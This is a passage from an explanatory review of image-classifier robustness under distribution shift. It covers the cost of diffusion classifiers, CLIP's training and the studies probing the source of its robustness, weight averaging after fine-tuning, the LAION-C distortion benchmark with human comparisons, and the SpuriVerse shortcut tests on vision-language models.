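A diffusion classifier needs one pass through the network for every combination of label and noise sample, whereas an ordinary network classifies an image in a single pass. On Waterbirds, Li, Kumar and Pathak used 100 noise samples for each of two labels, or 200 passes per image. For the 62 classes of FMoW, they used 100 samples per class and then 400 more for each of the five best candidates, or 8,200 passes. With Stable Diffusion and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, one image took about 1,000 seconds even when unlikely classes were dropped early, so the 50,000 validation images would take one graphics processor more than a year and a half.

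Chen and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations needed for 100 classes. Their autoregressive classifier reduces computation by calculating the likelihood in one pass per class and by using the coarse stages of the image to rule out most classes. Ruling out classes early saves computation because the first five stages contain only 55 of the image's 680 codes.

| Classifier | Billions of operations per image | ImageNet accuracy, 100 classes |
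|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 91.9% |
| Normalising flow | 9.2 | 51.1% |
| Autoregressive | 4,649 | 89.3% |
| Diffusion | 415,056 | 90.3% |

The autoregressive classifier uses 1/89 as much compute as the diffusion classifier, but still over 1,000 times as much as the ResNet, which is more accurate. The autoregressive classifier also lacks the diffusion classifier's robustness to sketches.

Other proposals reduce the number of noise samples. *Noise Matters* (2025) replaces random noise with noise optimised in advance. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains the diffusion model so that its error under a wrong label exceeds its error under the right one by a margin. This raised accuracy by 5 to 16 points on four face datasets. It also narrowed the gap in accuracy between using one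 noise level and using 100, which takes nearly 100 times as long. Because the training includes a discriminative term, the model no longer learns only what each class looks like.

Modelling features instead of images takes much less computation. In *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization*, Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replace a network's last layer with a mixture of several normal distributions for each class, so that photographs and sketches of dogs can form separate clusters. This adds little computation, but the mixtures can use only the information that the earlier layers keep. They also disrupt features with spurious correlations, because the mixtures would otherwise learn those too. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*, a survey from August 2026, still lists the repeated evaluation of every class as a drawback of classifiers that model the whole image.

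## CLIP and the effect of broader training data

Most of the methods so far are meant to get more out of a given set of images. The alternative is to keep an ordinary loss and collect broader training data. By 2020 the results of this approach were mixed, since even a network trained on 300 million images had shown no effective robustness in Taori and colleagues' comparison. CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021, did much better on shifted photographs than any earlier classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy.

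### Learning from captions

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector), and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained both on 400 million captioned images from the web, repeating four steps:

1. Take a batch of N images with their captions, and compute a vector of length 1 for each image and each caption.
2. Multiply the vectors of image i and caption j entry by entry, add up the results, and multiply the sum by a learned constant to get a score sᵢⱼ.
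3. Treat the N captions as classes, with the image's own caption as the right one, and compute the cross-entropy. Do the same for each caption, with the N images as classes.
4. Update both networks to lower the average of these losses.

For image i, the loss in the third step is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ]

This is called a contrastive loss. It is still an average over the training examples, so it gives no special weight to groups, domains or densities. *CLIP*, the OpenAI post that introduced the network, describes the task as picking the right caption out of 32,768, for which random guessing would give a loss of 10.4.

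*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper on CLIP, describes earlier work on learning from captions. In 2016, Joulin and colleagues trained AlexNet to predict words from the captions of Flickr photographs. For CLIP, OpenAI first tried to predict whole captions, but found that matching images to captions was 4 to 10 times as efficient.

To tell dogs from cats, a user gives the text encoder the phrases "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the phrase that fits the image better. If the similarities are 0.30 and 0.25, multiplying them by a learned constant of 100 gives scores of 30 and 25, and "dog" gets a probability of 99.3%. The two text vectors act as the weights of a linear classifier. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the user doesn't have to label any images.

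### Results in 2021

OpenAI compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both were right on 76.2% of the ordinary ImageNet test images. On ImageNetV2, the ResNet scored 64.3% and CLIP 70.1%. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts 64.4% at this ImageNet accuracy, so the ResNet is where one would expect and CLIP is 5.7 points above. On the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R, the ResNet scored 37.7% and CLIP 88.9%. (CLIP did better there than on ImageNet itself because it had only 200 classes to choose from.)

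OpenAI's explanation was that other classifiers "cheat" by optimising for the benchmark. To test this, the researchers optimised CLIP for ImageNet too, by fitting a linear classifier to its image features with ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven shifted data sets did not improve.

CLIP correctly classified only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits, where people score 99.75%. OpenAI gave this as an example of poor generalisation to images that the training data did not cover. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP had effective robustness on natural shifts, but was generally no more robust than standard ImageNet models on the benchmark's other kinds of test.

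### Five possible causes

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five differences that could explain CLIP's robustness.

| Possible cause | Test | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | Random subsets of the same data, in earlier studies | None |
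| Captions during training | The same ImageNet images with captions or with class labels | Little or none |
| Phrases used to name the classes | Over 100 combinations of phrases and class names | None beyond the effect of lower accuracy |
| Contrastive loss | Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet | Little or none |
| Training distribution | Flickr photographs instead of ImageNet | Large |

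To test the effect of captions, the researchers needed images with both a caption and a class label. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so they retrieved the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the training images. They then trained one model on the captions with CLIP's loss and another, with the same image encoder architecture, on the class labels with cross-entropy. The two kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

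The converse experiment removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images that produces a robust CLIP model when used for training. The researchers first trained a network on the images alone to match altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the full captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

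Some phrases did increase effective robustness, but only by making CLIP less accurate. Taori and colleagues' test of relative robustness excludes such gains. Replacing some of a model's answers with random ones has the same effect. If the ResNet-101 answered at random on 54% of images, it would score about 35.1% on ImageNet and 29.6% on ImageNetV2. Fisher vectors, with the same ImageNet accuracy, scored only 24.1% on ImageNetV2, so the random answers would have given the ResNet more than five points of effective robustness.

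These experiments are strong evidence that neither the captions nor the loss made CLIP robust. Captions helped indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied images that nobody had labelled. It is less clear which property of the training distribution mattered. Fang and colleagues credit its diversity, but they compared whole datasets, which differ in many ways, and their models were much less accurate than OpenAI's. A follow-up study, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

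### Removing images that resemble the test set

A collection of hundreds of millions of web images may contain the test images or very similar ones. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) examined LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images used to train open versions of CLIP. The study found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified about 69% of the sketches that had duplicates there and 35% of those without similar counterparts.

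That difference doesn't prove that the duplicates helped, since commonly copied sketches may also be easier to classify. To test whether they helped, the researchers removed images from the training data and retrained. They started with a deduplicated version of LAION containing 200 million images and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar. By this measure, the remaining data were no closer to the test set than ImageNet is.

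| Images removed for being too similar to | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 59.7% | 72.9% | 50.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 59.6% | 69.5% | 46.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 59.5% | 69.4% | 44.8% |
| Any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 58.6% | 67.9% | 44.1% |

An ordinary ImageNet model with 68% accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's advantage was therefore about 36 points, and removing the training images most similar to the test set reduced it by only five points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that this similarity is not the main reason for CLIP's robustness.

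Another of their experiments suggests that CLIP's performance depends on the relevance of its training data rather than its breadth. After they deleted the images least similar to the test sets, CLIP could match its original performance with the remaining 100 million images, a quarter of LAION-400M, so the deleted images seemed to contribute almost nothing to these scores.

### Removing a whole style

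Deleting the sketches that most resemble a test image leaves many other sketches in the training set. A model could learn from drawings of cats how drawings differ from photographs and apply this to a drawing of a dog. To rule this out, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2025) tried to remove every rendition, meaning sketches, paintings, clip art and other pictures with simplified or flat textures.

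They sorted 19,000 LAION images by hand into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers to do the same for all 200 million. Using a strict confidence threshold, they kept 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained pictures of the wrong kind. At least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier study's most thorough pruning, or about 12 million, were renditions.

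The table compares CLIP models trained on 57 million images each. The accuracies are averages over five photographic test sets and seven sets of renditions, after cleaning.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
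| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. The ratio between the rendition accuracy of photograph-only models and that of models trained on random samples stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images, so there was no sign that more photographs would close the gap. Photographs did help a little, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

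Even 17.8% may overestimate how well CLIP generalises from photographs alone, because about 5% of the held-out LAION images that the filter accepted as photographs were something else. If the same was true of the full training set, nearly 3 million such images remained in it.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web data "merely creates the illusion" of OOD generalisation. This fits the results on renditions. On the photographs in ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, however, the photograph-only model had the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION, so drawings don't explain CLIP's advantage there. Web photographs may cover the unusual viewpoints and settings in those test sets, but nobody has tested this by removing such photographs from the training data.

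Whether sketches count as OOD matters little to a developer who needs a classifier that can recognise them. Adding sketches to the training set more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by about one point. The gain on renditions was far larger than any special objective achieved in the DomainBed comparison. But the developer has to know that sketches will occur, or collect so much data that it includes them by chance.

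### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

Zero-shot CLIP is often less accurate on a particular task than a network trained for that task, so developers usually fine-tune CLIP on labelled images. Fang and colleagues cite a finding by Anders Andreassen and colleagues that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning loss rewards any feature that predicts the labels of the new images, and it doesn't penalise the network for losing accuracy on kinds of images missing from the new data.

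Wortsman and colleagues, in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), proposed keeping both sets of weights and averaging them:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ are the original weights, θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, and α a number between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so classifying an image takes no extra computation.

A linear example shows why a compromise between the original and fine-tuned classifiers can keep most of the advantages of each. Suppose each image is described by two numbers, shape and texture. In photographs, both average +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. In sketches, the texture number is only noise. The original classifier uses shape alone, and fine-tuning on photographs makes it use both equally.

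| Classifier | Weight on shape | Weight on texture | Photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 1 | 92% | 76% |
| Average of the two | 1 | 0.5 | 91% | 81% |

The averaged classifier keeps seven of the eight points gained on photographs and recovers five of the eight lost on sketches. Each of the original classifiers has the best possible weights for one kind of image, and accuracy changes slowly near its maximum, so it falls only slightly at first as the weights move halfway towards those of the other classifier.

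Deep networks aren't linear, so averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would usually produce a network that doesn't work. But Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high all along the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights. They relate this to earlier work on networks that, like these two, share part of their training. According to *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to text, averaging improves a fine-tuned model's OOD accuracy without lowering its ID accuracy.

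### New distortions and human observers

If web data contain almost every natural style, a test of OOD generalisation needs images that are rare on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) created *LAION-C* for this purpose, applying six artificial distortions, each at five strengths, to ImageNet test images. They merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could take the test too.

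Three results suggest that these images are further from the training data than ImageNet-C, an older set of blurred and noisy pictures. LAION images like those in ImageNet-C were easy to find, and models did much worse on the new set. A standard measure of the distance between two collections' features was also about 70 between LAION and the new images, but about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This evidence doesn't prove that LAION contains no such images, and the low accuracy could also mean that the new distortions destroy more information.

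The study tested 58 vision models, plus the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nineteen university students completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class. In the last column of the table, each of the first six rows shows which of the 16 vision models with published scores did best on that distortion, and the last row shows the best single model.

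| Distortion | Average person | Best person | GPT-4o | Best vision model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures with matching colours | 50.8% | 58.0% | 42.8% | 53.6% |
| Image redrawn as short vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 45.4% | 58.2% |
| Shifted strips and colours, as in a digital glitch | 71.0% | 78.7% | 65.1% | 78.2% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 80.1% | 98.6% |
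| Geometric shapes covering the image | 34.3% | 40.4% | 54.2% | 81.0% |
| Stickers cut from other pictures | 29.1% | 35.7% | 36.5% | 53.4% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 54.1% | 67.5% |

The best vision models roughly matched the best people on the first three distortions and did far better on the others. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 50.2%. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, so those two models' scores are weak evidence of what current general-purpose models can do.

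The human comparison is less precise than one would expect from the number of trials. The trials were split into two halves with one distortion each, so only about six people saw any given distortion, and the "best person" differs from row to row. The participants also had little time and no practice with the distortions.

People and models also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

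κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. If both are right 60% of the time, p_e is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. If their errors are unrelated, p_o is also 52% and κ is 0, while a κ of 0.4 would require a p_o of 71%. Most models had κ values between about 0.15 and 0.45, roughly the range that earlier studies found for older networks, so models had become more accurate without becoming much more human-like.

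At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues think that some models recognise the image from what is left of the background, which may be one reason for the difference.

Broader training data didn't always lead to a higher score on the distortions. Two vision transformers of the same basic size had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 85.5% and 85.4%, but the one pretrained on a larger ImageNet collection averaged 47.1% on the distortions, while the one pretrained as a CLIP model on LAION, a much broader dataset, averaged 36.4%. The models also differ in image resolution and patch size, so the training data may not have caused the gap.

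Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on 336,000 distorted images, which raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. Its accuracy on undistorted images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. Most of the distorted images therefore still contain enough information to be classified. As with renditions, training on the new kind of image removed most of the difficulty, but the test then no longer measured OOD generalisation.

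### Training on human judgements of similarity

Broad training data and special objectives can also be combined. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method that changes how a pretrained network organises images. The method uses a task in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

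The researchers froze a pretrained network and trained a small add-on to reproduce human choices. They used this modified network to generate millions of similar choices for a million ImageNet pictures, then fine-tuned other networks on those choices. Lampinen and Greff report that the fine-tuned networks agreed with people more often, learned new categories better from a single example, and were more accurate on distribution-shifted images. They compare each network with its version before fine-tuning, so the extra training on ImageNet pictures may account for some of the improvement.

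### Images chosen for spurious correlations

High scores on distorted images don't rule out reliance on shortcuts. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts in vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Nobody can list every spurious correlation in web data, so they worked backwards from mistakes:

1. They collected the 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o got wrong, out of 55,911 in existing benchmarks.
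2. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious feature might explain, and human reviewers kept 194 of them.
3. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it. In one case, the question was about the weather, and an umbrella might suggest rain on a sunny day.
4. They kept the 124 questions for which the feature lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points.

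They then tested 15 models. The table shows four of them. The last column is for questions drawn at random from the same benchmarks.

| Model | The 124 original images | Generated images with the feature | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (11 billion weights) | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
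| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model scored above 37.9% on the original images, which is worse than guessing. Such low scores were almost inevitable because the researchers chose 124 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. Any correct answers GPT-4o gave in the later test presumably came from variation between runs. Other models tend to make some of the same mistakes, so they score below chance too, much as choosing ImageNet-A's images by a ResNet-50's errors lowered the scores of similar networks.

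The 37.9% is therefore not an estimate of how often shortcuts mislead these models. The 124 questions are 0.2% of those the researchers started with, although the strict selection probably missed many other cases. The generated images are a fairer test, because GPT-4o had not already failed on them. The best score on them was 51.5%, but this is also lower than it would be for unselected questions, because the researchers kept a question only if the feature had misled at least one of three models on the generated images.

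All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and better instructions already helped some of them considerably. Prompting GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them raised its accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%, but lowered its accuracy on random questions from 80.5% to 78.6%.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether training on some shortcuts would protect a model against others. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated images for about four fifths of the correlations and tested it on original images for the rest. Accuracy on the unseen correlations rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, although the test had only about 25 questions. Overall performance fell by 14%, and the researchers suggest that the model had relied on the same shortcuts to answer ordinary questions correctly.
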